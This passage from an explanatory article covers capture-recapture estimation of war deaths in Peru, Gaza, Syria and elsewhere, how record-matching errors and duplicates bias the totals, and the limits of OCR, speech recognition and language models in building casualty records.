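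A fourth list would allow analysts to test the three-list assumption, but only among people on the fourth list. The table would then have sixteen rows, and filling the one still empty would require an assumption about all four lists together. Each extra list helps by weakening the assumption, but Jewell and colleagues warn that the assumption becomes very hard to explain, even to people with good statistical training, let alone to the families of the dead. Where the assumptions are too uncertain, they suggest publishing a lower bound, and perhaps an upper one, instead of an estimate.

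### Dividing the dead into groups

Analysts can reduce the problem of unequal chances by stratifying, which means dividing the deaths into groups whose members had similar chances of being listed and estimating each group separately. In the example of 1,000 deaths, separating the well-known victims from the others gives 500 × 500 / 500 = 500 for the first group and 250 × 250 / 125 = 500 for the second, which add up to the correct total.

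Nobody records who was well known, so analysts divide the dead by place, period or perpetrator and hope that these groupings capture most of the difference in people's chances of being listed. Each division leaves fewer people in each group, and in some groups no one may appear on a particular combination of lists. Analysts may also be tempted to divide again if they dislike some of the estimates, which Manrique-Vallier and colleagues compare to trying statistical tests until one gives the desired answer.

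Records also lack the details needed to divide them into groups. In *From disparate lists to population estimates*, Gargiulo (2025) studies homicides in Colombia's armed conflict and treats the whole process as three problems of missing data: identifiers that would link a victim's records, details about listed victims, and victims on no list. Analysts can fill in missing details from similar records, but this adds another assumption.

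### Choosing among models

Even with three lists, an analyst can include or leave out the term for each pair of lists in a log-linear model. On the raw Gaza counts, leaving out one pair term at a time gives estimated totals of about 50,600, 53,100 and 79,700 deaths. With more lists, the number of possible models quickly becomes very large.

Some analysts use judgement to decide which dependencies between sources to include in the model. For the war in Bosnia, analysts at the Yugoslavia tribunal made two-list estimates for pairs of sources, assumed that pairs with unusually high or low results were dependent, and included terms for those pairs. Other analysts choose the model that best balances fit against simplicity. This method ignores the uncertainty about which model is right, and models that fit about equally well can give very different totals.

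Model averaging combines the estimates of many models instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to the models that the data support better. This is an improvement because the final range reflects disagreement among the models. But the weights depend on how well each model fits the people on the lists, and a model can fit them well and still be wrong about people missing from every list. Dulce Rubio and colleagues make a stronger objection, that models with different patterns of dependence make different assumptions about the empty cell. At most one of these models can be correct, and averaging its estimate with several incorrect ones doesn't produce a correct estimate.

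Latent-class models assume that the dead belonged to several hidden groups, each with its own chance of appearing on each list, and that the lists were independent within each group. A computer estimates the number of groups, their sizes and their members' chances of appearing on each list. One group might be likely to appear on a church list and unlikely to appear on a government list, while the opposite is true of another group. Older models from ecology can't represent this, because they assume that an animal that is hard to catch in one trap is hard to catch in all of them.

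Manrique-Vallier and colleagues think latent-class models suit casualty data better than log-linear ones, since differences between victims are usually the main reason lists depend on each other. The reasoning is good, but it shows only that the model is plausible. If a group of victims had almost no chance of being on any list, the data contain almost no information about how large the group was, so its size remains a guess. One proposal is to estimate only the number of people whose chance of being recorded was above a stated minimum, instead of the total.

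### The dispute over Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported in 2003 on the war of 1980 to 2000 between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. A team of 18 people matched about 24,000 records from six lists and found 21,951 distinct victims. The commission's statisticians estimated that about 69,280 people had died, and attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path, 30% to the state and the rest to others.

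The statisticians couldn't estimate Shining Path's killings directly because the lists of its victims overlapped too little. The commission's own list held 9,034 of the group's 9,336 known victims, while the other lists mostly recorded killings by the state. One human rights organisation listed 2,933 people killed by the state and 78 killed by Shining Path. The statisticians therefore estimated Shining Path's killings together with the state's and then separated the two. They also divided the country into 59 regions, which left so few people in each that they had to merge the four smallest lists into one. This reduced the number of observable patterns of overlap from 63 to 7.

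In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the commission's figures. He objected to its indirect method of estimating the deaths caused by Shining Path, and estimated a total of about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for more of them than Shining Path.

The same year, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), who had helped produce the commission's estimate, revisited it with more data and a latent-class model. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* added a list of 20,468 records that the Peruvian government had published in 2006, of which 12,442 attributed the killing to Shining Path. The seven lists documented 34,962 people and now overlapped enough to estimate Shining Path's killings directly. The paper gave a conservative estimate of 58,234 deaths (95% interval 56,741 to 61,289) and a more liberal one of 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387).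 In both estimates, Shining Path killed more people than the armed forces did.

The government's list provides evidence that no reanalysis of the old lists could. It raised the number of documented victims of Shining Path from 9,336 to 17,687, so the commission was right that the original lists had missed a great many. The commission's total was probably somewhat too high, since both newer estimates are lower, though both are still well above 48,000.

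The new list also makes it harder to believe that the state killed more people than Shining Path. The seven lists attribute 12,901 deaths to the state, about 4,800 fewer than to Shining Path. For the state to have killed more people overall, it would have to be responsible for at least 4,800 more of the unrecorded or unattributed deaths than Shining Path was. That is possible, but human rights groups concentrated on killings by the state, so those deaths were the least likely to go unrecorded.

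The authors were reviewing their own earlier work and took some precautions. Two of them made the calculations and hid the results from the third, who proposed how to subdivide regions using only outside knowledge of the conflict. But the estimates determined which regions needed subdividing. The two final intervals do not overlap, although the same people produced them from the same lists. Such an interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after analysts choose a model and a way of dividing the data, and in Peru those choices made a larger difference than that remaining uncertainty.

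### The estimate for Gaza

Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated that 64,260 people had died of injuries in Gaza by 30 June 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. They filled in missing details, fitted several log-linear models that included age, sex and month of death, and averaged them. The simple three-list formula gives a similar figure, 64,700.

The health ministry's toll for the same period was 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate of 64,260. The estimate is therefore 70% above the ministry's toll, not 41% above it, a distinction that news headlines about the study got wrong.

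The ministry's toll is higher than the 29,271 named people on the three lists because it also includes unidentified bodies. The ministry had therefore probably counted at least 8,600 of the roughly 35,000 people on no list without being able to name them. The estimate of deaths missing from its toll is closer to 26,400.

The choice of model makes a large difference here too. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* that plausible models of the same three lists had confidence intervals running from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. They also criticize the estimate for not being independent of the official figures, since two of the three lists came from the health ministry.

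That criticism does not invalidate the estimate statistically, because log-linear models can allow for dependence between the hospital list and the survey, and among people with an obituary the two lists overlapped less than they would by chance. The larger problem is that someone who believes the ministry invents deaths has no reason to accept an estimate built largely on its records, and there are too few obituaries to settle the matter by themselves.

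Jamaluddine and Checchi published the data and code, so other researchers could redo the analysis. Dulce Rubio and colleagues kept the assumption about the three-way term but applied it within groups defined by sex, age and month of death. They used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to estimate how the chance of being listed varied between groups. They also handled missing details differently. Only about 3% of the 29,271 people lacked an age or a month of death, but nearly all of these people appeared only in obituaries, so the gaps were far from random.

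Their estimate was 59,441, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. The paper mistakenly describes this as about 26% above the official death toll. The estimate is 57% above the ministry's figure of 37,877, or equivalently, the ministry's figure is 36% below the estimate. The ministry's figure is about a quarter below the estimate only at the very bottom of the interval. Like nearly all such estimates, this one is calculated as if the matching were perfect.

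In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) start instead from the official toll. They divide the reported deaths by a reporting rate, the share of deaths that the ministry reports. They draw this rate repeatedly from a range of plausible values and do the same for the ages and sexes of the dead, so the final figures reflect both uncertainties. Other approaches had not modelled the reporting error directly.

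The method is useful for showing how uncertain a figure is, but its results can't confirm the earlier estimates. Middle East Eye reports that the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, where the work was done, estimated 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues used an official toll of 45,541 for Gaza, which implies that 58% of deaths were reported. Jamaluddine and colleagues had found almost exactly the same rate, but their study was one of those from which Gómez-Ugarte's team took its range of rates.

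### A survey that used no lists

The Gaza Mortality Survey was independent of the ministry's records. Spagat and colleagues designed it, and the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research carried it out between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers visited 2,000 households and asked one adult in each to name everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began. They then asked what had happened to each person. Listing the whole household first discourages people from adding dead relatives who lived elsewhere and might also be reported by another family.

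The households had 9,729 members, of whom 393 had died violently. Spagat and colleagues weighted the answers to match Gaza's population by age, sex, region, household size and type of dwelling. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, which is 34.7% lower. They also estimated 8,540 more deaths from other causes than expected without a war.

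The survey and the capture-recapture study cover different periods, so their totals should not match, but the ratio of each estimate to the ministry's toll can be compared. If the ministry had missed the same share of deaths by January 2025 as Jamaluddine and colleagues found for June 2024, the total in January would have been about 83,300, inside the survey's interval. Applying the survey's ratio to the ministry's June 2024 toll gives about 58,000, inside the capture-recapture interval.

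This agreement is important because the two methods can go wrong for different reasons. The survey does not depend on matching names, on the ministry's records, or on any assumption about people missing from all three lists, and the capture-recapture study does not depend on which households interviewers could reach. The ministry's toll was therefore probably not inflated overall, and it probably missed many deaths. Spagat and colleagues say the agreement strengthens confidence in both methods, even though Spagat had earlier co-written the warnings by Jewell and colleagues about capture-recapture.

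The survey's agreement with the capture-recapture estimate supports the estimate's rough size but doesn't show that its assumption about the empty cell, the deaths missing from every list, was right. Both intervals are wide, and a survey with a margin of 11,600 deaths either way can't distinguish between a model that gives 55,000 and one that gives 70,000. Agreement in Gaza also doesn't validate the method in wars where the lists were produced differently, or show whether any particular name on the ministry's lists is correct.

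Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, raised serious criticisms of the survey in a letter published by *The Lancet Global Health* in June 2026. *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* (Steigman, 2026) summarises their case that the interviewers departed from the sampling plan, working in overlapping areas and covering only small parts of them. The most striking evidence is that one team, called Gaza9 in the data, did about 8% of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths.

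Spagat and colleagues had already reported this team's results. Without its data, the estimate falls to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), and the ministry's toll is 23% below it instead of 35%. They explained that the team worked in heavily attacked areas and in three sampling areas within shelters that prioritize families with casualties. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference. If some shelters take in bereaved families, fewer such families live elsewhere, and a sample that left those shelters out would underestimate the deaths.

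It doesn't explain why the households were so small. Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that Gaza9's households averaged about 3.7 people, and those of another team, Gaza3, only 2.8, while the average in Gaza is 5.5. Deaths can't account for this, because the interviewers counted everyone who had lived in the household before the war. Either these teams found unusually small households or they failed to list some living members, which would make the death rate look too high. Zlochin also says that without the two teams' data, the estimate falls by more than a fifth and is no longer clearly different from the ministry's toll.

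The survey is firm evidence that the ministry had not exaggerated the number of violent deaths, but weaker evidence of how many it had missed. The close match between 41% and 34.7% therefore supports the capture-recapture estimate less than it appears to, though nothing in the criticism suggests that the true toll was below the ministry's count.

Other gaps in the survey make its estimate too low. Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they spoke to people who had fled those areas. If death rates were higher among those who stayed, the estimate could rise by between 7% and 27%. The survey also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

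Some deaths probably escape both methods. Like any household survey, this one missed families with no survivors. Such families also have fewer relatives to fill in the ministry's form or post an obituary, so unless a hospital identified the bodies, they may be on none of the three lists. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate the number of unlisted dead, assuming that they sufficiently resemble the listed dead. Entire families killed together are among the least likely to fit that assumption.

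## How duplicates, false matches and invented records change an estimate

Errors in the records can change the length of a list, the overlap between lists, or both. A few dozen errors can change a two-list capture-recapture estimate by a hundred deaths or more.

The example in the table starts with 1,000 dead. List A has 600 of them, list B has 500, and 300 people are on both. The documented count is 800, and the formula *A* × *B* / *M* gives the correct total of 1,000. Each later row changes one thing.

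| What goes wrong | List A | List B | On both | Documented count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 500 | 300 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Analysts miss a tenth of the true matches | 600 | 500 | 270 | 830 | 1,111 |
| Analysts make 30 false matches | 600 | 500 | 330 | 770 | 909 |
| A contains 60 invented people | 660 | 500 | 300 | 860 | 1,100 |
| Both lists contain the same 60 invented people | 660 | 560 | 360 | 860 | 1,027 |
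| B partly copies A | 600 | 500 | 400 | 700 | 750 |

### Missed and false matches

Missing 30 of the 300 true matches adds 30 to the documented count and takes 30 off the overlap. List A then appears to include 54% of the people on list B instead of 60%, so A looks less complete than it is and the estimate of unrecorded deaths is too high. A false match treats someone who is only on A and someone who is only on B as the same person. This lowers the documented count by one, raises the overlap by one, and makes both lists look more complete than they are.

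A matching error changes the estimate more than it changes the count. In the example, each match gained or lost changes the estimate by about three deaths, which is the estimated total divided by the number of people on both lists. The effect is much larger where that overlap is small. The ministry's survey and the obituaries from Gaza had 548 people in common and gave a two-list estimate of about 44,100, so one match more or less would change that estimate by about 80 deaths.

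*Estimating the size of unobserved populations in human rights* (Mejia, 2016) uses even fewer matches to estimate how many children the army took during El Salvador's civil war. The Salvadoran group Pro-Búsqueda had usable DNA samples for 374 families looking for a child and 95 adults looking for their families, with 13 matches between the two groups. Mejia tried five sets of assumptions, for example that a third of the 95 were legal adoptees, or that some of the children investigators had traced would have come forward anyway. The estimates ran from 3,215 down to 1,154. These figures are too high because the calculation adds the 13 matched cases to 374 and 95, which already include them. Without that error, the formula gives 2,733 for the first set of assumptions and 657 for the last. The lower figure is less than the 934 family cases that Pro-Búsqueda had already opened.

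Strict matching rules are a common cause of missed matches. *Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources for estimating prevalence* compares records of drug users in treatment and in prison in England. It found 13,731 exact matches and another 3,813 possible ones. If all the possible matches are real, accepting only exact matches would make a two-list estimate 28% too high.

Missed and false matches can also cancel out. If analysts miss 30 true matches and make 30 false ones, the overlap is still 300 and the estimate is still 1,000. A two-list estimate shifts with the difference between the two kinds of error, which *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (Račinskij, Smith and van der Heijden, 2019) calls the net linkage error. In its test, HRDAG's matching model for Syria made 3,089 false matches and missed 4,521 true ones, but the number of matches it declared was only 4.5% too low. If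 the overlap between two lists were too low by the same percentage, the estimate would be about 5% too high.

Merging doubtful pairs lowers both the documented count and the estimate. If the two records are on different lists, the merge takes one person off the documented count and adds one to the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. If they are on the same list, the merge shortens that list, which also lowers the estimate. Suppose that in the example 285 matches are clear and another 30 are doubtful. Merging none of the doubtful pairs gives a documented count of 815 and an estimate of 1,053, while merging all of them gives 785 and 952.

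HRDAG's rule for Sri Lanka, to merge records unless there is strong evidence against it, would therefore lower an estimate by more than it lowers the count. Calculating the estimate with the doubtful pairs merged, and again with them kept separate, shows how much it depends on them.

### Duplicates, invented people and copied records

Invented people who are only on A lengthen it without adding to the overlap, so B seems to have missed more people than it did. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains Brenner's general rule for false cases on one of two lists, in the context of disease records. The estimate equals the true total divided by the share of that list's cases that are real. Here 600 of A's 660 entries are real, so the estimate is 1.1 times the true total.

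Duplicates left in a list have the same effect, since each extra copy counts as another invented person. The 2013 version of the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) list, which Mejia examined, had 57,414 usable records but only 50,855 distinct combinations of name, date and province. Leaving the repeats in would raise a two-list estimate by about 13%, unless some of them were different people who shared all three details.

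Invented people who appear on both lists raise the estimate by lengthening the lists, but lower it by adding to the overlap. In the example, the estimate rises by 27 while the documented count rises by 60. With shorter lists, the estimate can fall. If A and B each hold 100 of the 1,000 dead and share 10, the estimate is again 1,000. Adding ten invented people to both lists would cut it to 605, because half of the overlap would be fictitious. Fabricated records that reach several lists can therefore make the estimate miss real deaths while inflating the documented count.

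Copying has a similar effect on the overlap, even if every record is genuine. In the last row of the table, B collected 250 records itself, 150 of which are also on A, and copied another 250 from A. The documented count of 700 is correct, but the estimate of 750 is far too low because 400 of B's 500 records are on A, which makes A look 80% complete. Removing the copies returns the estimate to 1,000.

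### Three lists

With three lists, a missed match doesn't always raise the estimate. The three-list formula multiplies by the number of people found on all three, so undercounting them can lower the result.

Missed matches could have raised or lowered the estimate from the Gaza lists. Errors there are most likely in matching the obituaries, which mostly lack ID numbers. The published counts give a total of about 64,700. If analysts had missed a tenth of their matches between obituaries and the other lists, the formula would have given about 73,500. But if they had failed to match only the obituaries of 20 of the 197 people on all three lists, it would have given about 61,300. An analyst therefore can't assume that the bias runs in the same direction as with two lists, and has to recalculate the total with the possible errors included.

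### Correcting the overlap

If analysts know the precision and recall of their matching, they can correct the overlap between two lists:

true overlap = observed overlap × precision / recall

Multiplying the number of declared matches by precision removes the false ones, and dividing the result by recall adds back the missed ones. Suppose a program declares 320 matches between A and B, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 96%. Then 288 of its matches are real, and because these are 96% of all the real matches, the corrected number is 300. Using 300 matches instead of 320 raises the estimate from 938 to 1,000.

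Measuring precision and recall usually requires checking a sample of the matching. Ding and Fienberg proposed this for census counts in 1994. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, offers a simpler version. Reviewers carefully rematch a random sample of records from one list. They score a record 1 if the program missed its match, −1 if the program gave it a false match, and 0 otherwise. They then scale the total up to the whole list and add it to the observed overlap.

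Because the correction rests on a sample, it makes the estimate less precise. With perfect matching, the estimate in the example has a standard error of about 26 deaths. If the program misses a tenth of the matches and reviewers check 100 of A's 600 records, Račinskij's formula gives a standard error of about 47. In simulations, the uncorrected estimates were up to 4.5% too high. The corrected estimates were almost exactly right on average, but their standard errors were two to five times as large as with perfect matching. The method also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, which is optimistic for casualty records, since HRDAG's reviewers disagreed on 4% to 5% of the Syrian pairs they both judged.

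Reviewers' time is expensive, so some statisticians have looked for ways to estimate matching errors without them. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) uses the number of matches the program gives each record. If list A were complete, every record on B should have exactly one match. A record with none would reveal a missed match, and a record with three would have at least two false ones. Casualty lists are never complete, so a record without a match may describe someone who isn't on A. To distinguish such records from missed matches, the method needs either a program that misses almost no true matches or assumptions about which errors in names and dates tend to occur together.

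Račinskij and colleagues estimate the total from the share of record pairs that match, without deciding which pairs those are. Lists of 600 and 500 records make 300,000 pairs. If 300 of those are matches, the share is one in 1,000, and the estimated total is the inverse, 1,000. A Fellegi-Sunter model can estimate the share directly, but only if agreement on one field is independent of agreement on the others. Relatives who die together break that assumption, as they do in ordinary matching. Both methods also assume that neither list contains duplicates or invented people, so they suit official statistics better than lists of war dead.

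### When one correction isn't enough

The correction uses one precision and one recall for all records, so it goes wrong when these differ between groups. Suppose the 1,000 dead are divided equally between two regions, each with 300 people on A, 250 on B and 150 on both. The program finds every match in the first region but only 80% in the second, where clerks wrote the names in a different script. Overall recall is 90%, and correcting both regions with that figure gives 450 deaths in the first and 563 in the second. The total is nearly right, but the second region appears to have suffered 25% more deaths than the first, when each had 500. If reviewers had checked only records from the first region, they would have found no errors and left the total at 1,111.

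Matching errors often affect some groups more than others, and the dead whom a court most wants to compare may be the ones whose records are hardest to match. In Sierra Leone's Ebola database, the 20 most common surnames covered 74.1% of 66,563 records, according to *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*. A shared surname there is weak evidence that two records describe the same person, so false matches are more likely than where names are more varied. Matches are easier to miss for women who change their surname on marriage. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* reports that match rates can be lower among vulnerable or deprived people.

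Errors can also depend on the date of death. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of nine communities in Yemen, found surprisingly high death rates in several places before the pandemic. This may be because informants remembered older deaths less accurately, which would have led analysts to miss more matches for the earlier period and overestimate its toll. In a war, the same error could make violence seem to decline when it had not.

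Analysts can deal with this by measuring precision and recall separately for each group. Each group then needs its own sample of checked records, and the estimate for each group becomes less precise.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

A correction still produces a single overlap, but the records may be consistent with many. In Sadinle's linkage-averaging, the analyst takes each plausible grouping that the Bayesian matching produces, counts how many people are on each combination of lists, and calculates a range for the total. The final range averages over all of these. If three groupings of lists A and B were equally likely and gave overlaps of 270, 300 and 330, the final range would combine ranges centred on about 1,111, 1,000 and 909, and would be wider than a range based on any one of them.

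Sadinle proved that this gives the same answer as a Bayesian model that does the matching and estimation together, provided the estimate uses only the counts for each combination of lists. Analysts can therefore do the matching once and try several capture-recapture models on the results.

The test used the three lists of civilians killed in San Salvador. Averaging over possible matchings and seven capture-recapture models gave an estimate of 13,432 killings, with a 99% interval of 5,627 to 25,404. Uncertainty about the matching accounted for 12% of the variance, and uncertainty about which model was right accounted for 77%. Leaving out the matching uncertainty would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 6%. A latent-class model gave a similar estimate of 13,924, with matching accounting for 6.3% of the variance.

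So in San Salvador the choice of model mattered far more than the doubtful matches, though that may not hold elsewhere. The program had ruled out all but 699 of 2.2 million pairs, and the share due to matching varied from under 3% to 12% depending on the model. Sadinle found no way to tell in advance whether it would be large. The averaging also accounts only for uncertainty that the matching model captures. If the model consistently joins too many records, nearly all the groupings it produces will have the same error, and the averaged estimate will be too low.

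Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025), in *War-time mortality in Sudan*, applied a similar idea to a current war. They had 6,715 records from two surveys and social media obituaries. Many were incomplete and had very common names such as Mohamed and Ahmed. They scored each possible duplicate or match from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (certain). In each of 1,000 runs, a computer merged each uncertain pair with a probability that depended on its score, then estimated total deaths from the merged lists. For Khartoum State, the median estimate was 61,202 deaths from all causes between April 2023 and June 2024, with a 95% interval of 22,286 to 209,151.

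The weak point is the probabilities, which Dahab and colleagues estimated by filling gaps in the records with values drawn at random from other records and checking how often an uncertain pair became a certain one. But two records of the same man will usually disagree if a random name fills the gap in one of them. The method may therefore merge too few pairs and make the estimate too high, although the team rescaled the probabilities, which should offset some of this. Still, an interval whose upper end is nine times its lower end reflects the uncertainty better than a narrow one that assumes perfect matching.

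### Two versions of the Syrian lists

Lists also change after analysts receive them. Mejia compared what three Syrian groups sent to HRDAG in 2013 with what they sent in 2014 for the same period of the war. SNHR's list had grown by about 24,000 distinct records. The VDC had dropped or altered more than 7,000 records and added or altered about as many. The list of the Syrian Center for Statistics and Research (SCSR) had grown by about 4,000.

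Mejia then used log-linear models to estimate the deaths in Homs province from January 2012 to April 2013 with each version. The same model fitted best both times, but the estimates differed by about 91,000 deaths.

| Homs, January 2012 to April 2013 | 2013 version | 2014 version |
|---|---|---|
| Documented count | 10,663 | 15,124 |
| People on the SCSR list | 5,647 | 5,543 |
| People on the SCSR list and at least one other | 4,849 | 1,372 |
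| Estimated number on no list | 20,075 | 106,874 |
| Estimated total | 30,738 | 121,998 |

Mejia cautions that HRDAG matched the records with a trained program in 2013 and entirely by human review in 2014. The change in matching probably caused most of the jump. In 2013, 86% of the people on the SCSR list in Homs were also on another list, but in 2014 only 25% were. Of the SCSR list's 47,102 distinct records for the whole country, 46,897 were unchanged in the second version, as were about 89% of the records on each of the other two lists. Changes of that size can't easily explain why about 3,500 people in Homs no longer matched anyone on another list, so many of them are probably missed matches.

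The higher estimate is also implausible, because it would mean that the number of people killed in one province in sixteen months was more than a third of the number all the groups together documented across Syria in ten years. Yet its standard error was only 13,017, and that of the lower estimate was 1,660. Both standard errors were calculated as if the matching were correct, so neither reflected how much the total would change with the other version of the data.

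## Language models that turn documents and testimony into records

Most casualty records begin as other material, such as scanned hospital registers, recorded interviews or newspaper reports. Several programs now work in sequence to turn these into rows of a table. One extracts the text from a page or transcribes speech, another may translate the text, and a language model then identifies names, dates, places and numbers of victims and labels the kind of violence. Each program usually receives only the previous one's output, so an early error looks like ordinary text in later steps.

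### Reading scanned pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image of a page into text. HRDAG (2024) studied how OCR affects language models, using case files from the Innocence Project New Orleans, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people. Like many war archives, the files are old, badly scanned and full of names. HRDAG had four models search for police officers' names in two of the files. The models found 88% to 97% of the names in a blurry 185-page typed exhibit, but only 27% to 45% of those in a clear five-page report from 1988 in neat handwriting, which HRDAG's analyst had guessed would be easier.

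Page layout probably caused much of the problem. The report's first page listed several officers in a box, and the OCR program read the boxes out of order, so the officers' names ended up in a sentence about an emergency-room doctor. The resulting text did not identify them as police. Hospital registers and morgue ledgers consist mostly of boxes and columns, so the same error could attach one patient's date of death to another patient's name.

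In the typed exhibit, the program turned "Lynn Anderson" and "Doug Gremillion" into "Ypas Anderson" and "Doug Cremmillion". A matching rule that tolerates small spelling differences would recover Gremillion, but a loose rule might treat James Dupuis and James Ducos, two crime-lab photographers mentioned in the same file, as one person.

HRDAG's basic safeguard is to check that any name a model extracts appears in the text it was given. This catches names that the model invents or changes. *Using large language models for structured information extraction*, by Ibrahim and Shah, gives an example in which the transcript names a murder victim as Cathy Ulfers and the model returns "Cather Ulfers". A simple search would flag that error, but not "Cremmillion", which the OCR program introduced into the text. Only someone who looks at the scan can find that one.

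Some models can read the page image directly, but in 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 67% of officers' names this way, compared with 93% from text. By 2026 HRDAG was giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 both the text and the image, because the image shows features such as redaction bars and the layout of an address.

### Transcribing testimony

Speech recognition makes hours of recorded interviews searchable, but the programs sometimes produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. *HalluAudio* (2026) describes a test in which models were given only white noise and asked what the speaker said. GPT-4o-Audio produced a line about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." Another model correctly reported noise. Interviews with survivors contain long silences and background noise, so transcripts of their testimony could include similar errors.

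*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading speech recognisers on recordings of company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. The team picked 3,611 clips on which the programs tended to disagree, and annotators marked any words that had no counterpart in the audio. All seven programs invented text, in between 21% and 44% of the clips depending on the program. Because the team chose difficult clips, these figures don't show how often the programs invent text in ordinary use.

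Most of the inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", which would do little harm in a witness statement. But even for the three programs whose inventions were mainly minor, a language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severely distorting the meaning. Comparing two programs' transcripts catches only some inventions, because the programs often invent the same phrases. The best automatic detector that Barański and colleagues tried on one of the programs missed about four in ten of the affected clips, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

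Speech models can invent much more text when the sound is poor. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low rates of invented text for two models on one set of recordings, but up to 20% on a noisier set of telephone conversations. Testimony from a displaced witness on a bad phone line is closer to the noisy set. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a failure of grounding, in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript, though they don't claim to have found the complete cause. For now, the practical answer is to store each extracted name or number with its time in the recording, so that someone can listen to the passage.

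### Translation and the language of the question

Errors accumulate when one program's output feeds another, and they are worse in languages with little training data. *Lost in Speech* (2026) describes this for news articles in Kazakh, Russian and English that one program read aloud and another transcribed. Kazakh was especially affected. In *Improving LLM-driven information extraction* (2024), Ibrahim and Passmore leave documents in Spanish, Tamil and Sinhala for future work. HRDAG's casualty work depends on such documents, and good results on English court files are weak evidence of how a model would handle a Tamil witness statement.

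Mistranslating a single word can also change a death toll. The English word "casualties" includes the wounded as well as the dead, so translating it as "deaths" may count living people as dead. Keeping names in their original script beside the translation lets a reviewer check whether two English spellings came from the same name.

Asking a chatbot for a death toll is riskier still, because the model may answer from its training data instead of from a document. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. The strikes came from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records deadly events worldwide. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language. The model's estimates were on average 34% lower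 in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

The model was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe something else, in the attackers' languages. Several answers in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes instead described the deaths of 13 Turks in a cave in 2021, for which the Kurdish group PKK was responsible.

GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls in Hebrew than in Arabic, but where Steinert and Kazenwadel could find Arabic news reports from the days after a strike, its tolls in both languages were well above the reported ones. The difference therefore does not show that the Hebrew answers hid deaths or that the Arabic ones were right. The model seems to have confused individual strikes with deadlier ones or with running totals for a whole war. A smaller check with GPT-4 found the same difference between languages.

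Those models are old. In the closest recent test, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian), the answers averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. Current models still answer differently depending on the language, but Chupilkin tested opinions, so the gap in death tolls may have narrowed or closed since GPT-4.

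Giving the model documents to read helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if the documents disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they largely favour the same languages when sources conflict. A casualty recorder should therefore extract each source's figure separately and leave people to decide between them. Asking the same question about the same documents in two languages, as in *Where's Waldo?* (2026), would also be worthwhile.

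### Finding names in long files

Before language models, HRDAG could search for names with fixed patterns, such as a word like "Detective" followed by capitalised words. Ibrahim and Shah tested one such pattern on the New Orleans files. About 85% of the names it found in police reports were correct, but it found only 52% of the officers in those reports and 43% of those in court transcripts.

HRDAG then compared ways of using language models on the same kind of files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 93% of the officers when it read one page at a time, but only 48% when it received the whole document at once. However, only 49% of the names it returned when reading page by page were officers on the list, compared with 82% for the whole document.

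HRDAG wasn't very worried by this, because the prompt also asked for each person's role and the context of the mention. One model returned the name Thomas Burns with a note that he was the victim's father and not a police officer, which makes him easy to filter out. The same mistake in a casualty list would count a victim's father among the dead, so asking for the role is at least as important there. The filter depends on the model describing the role correctly, though, and HRDAG did not report precision after filtering.

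Models miss some people more often than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 18% of single-word names and 5% of longer ones. In a war archive, the people known by only one name may be those with no relative to give their full name.

Files on killings can also endanger witnesses if they leave the organisation's computers. Two Mixtral models, which can run locally, found 76% and 69% of the names, fewer than Claude. According to HRDAG's *News*, human rights groups have since launched a cooperative to build their own computing and AI infrastructure.

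### Colombia's newspapers

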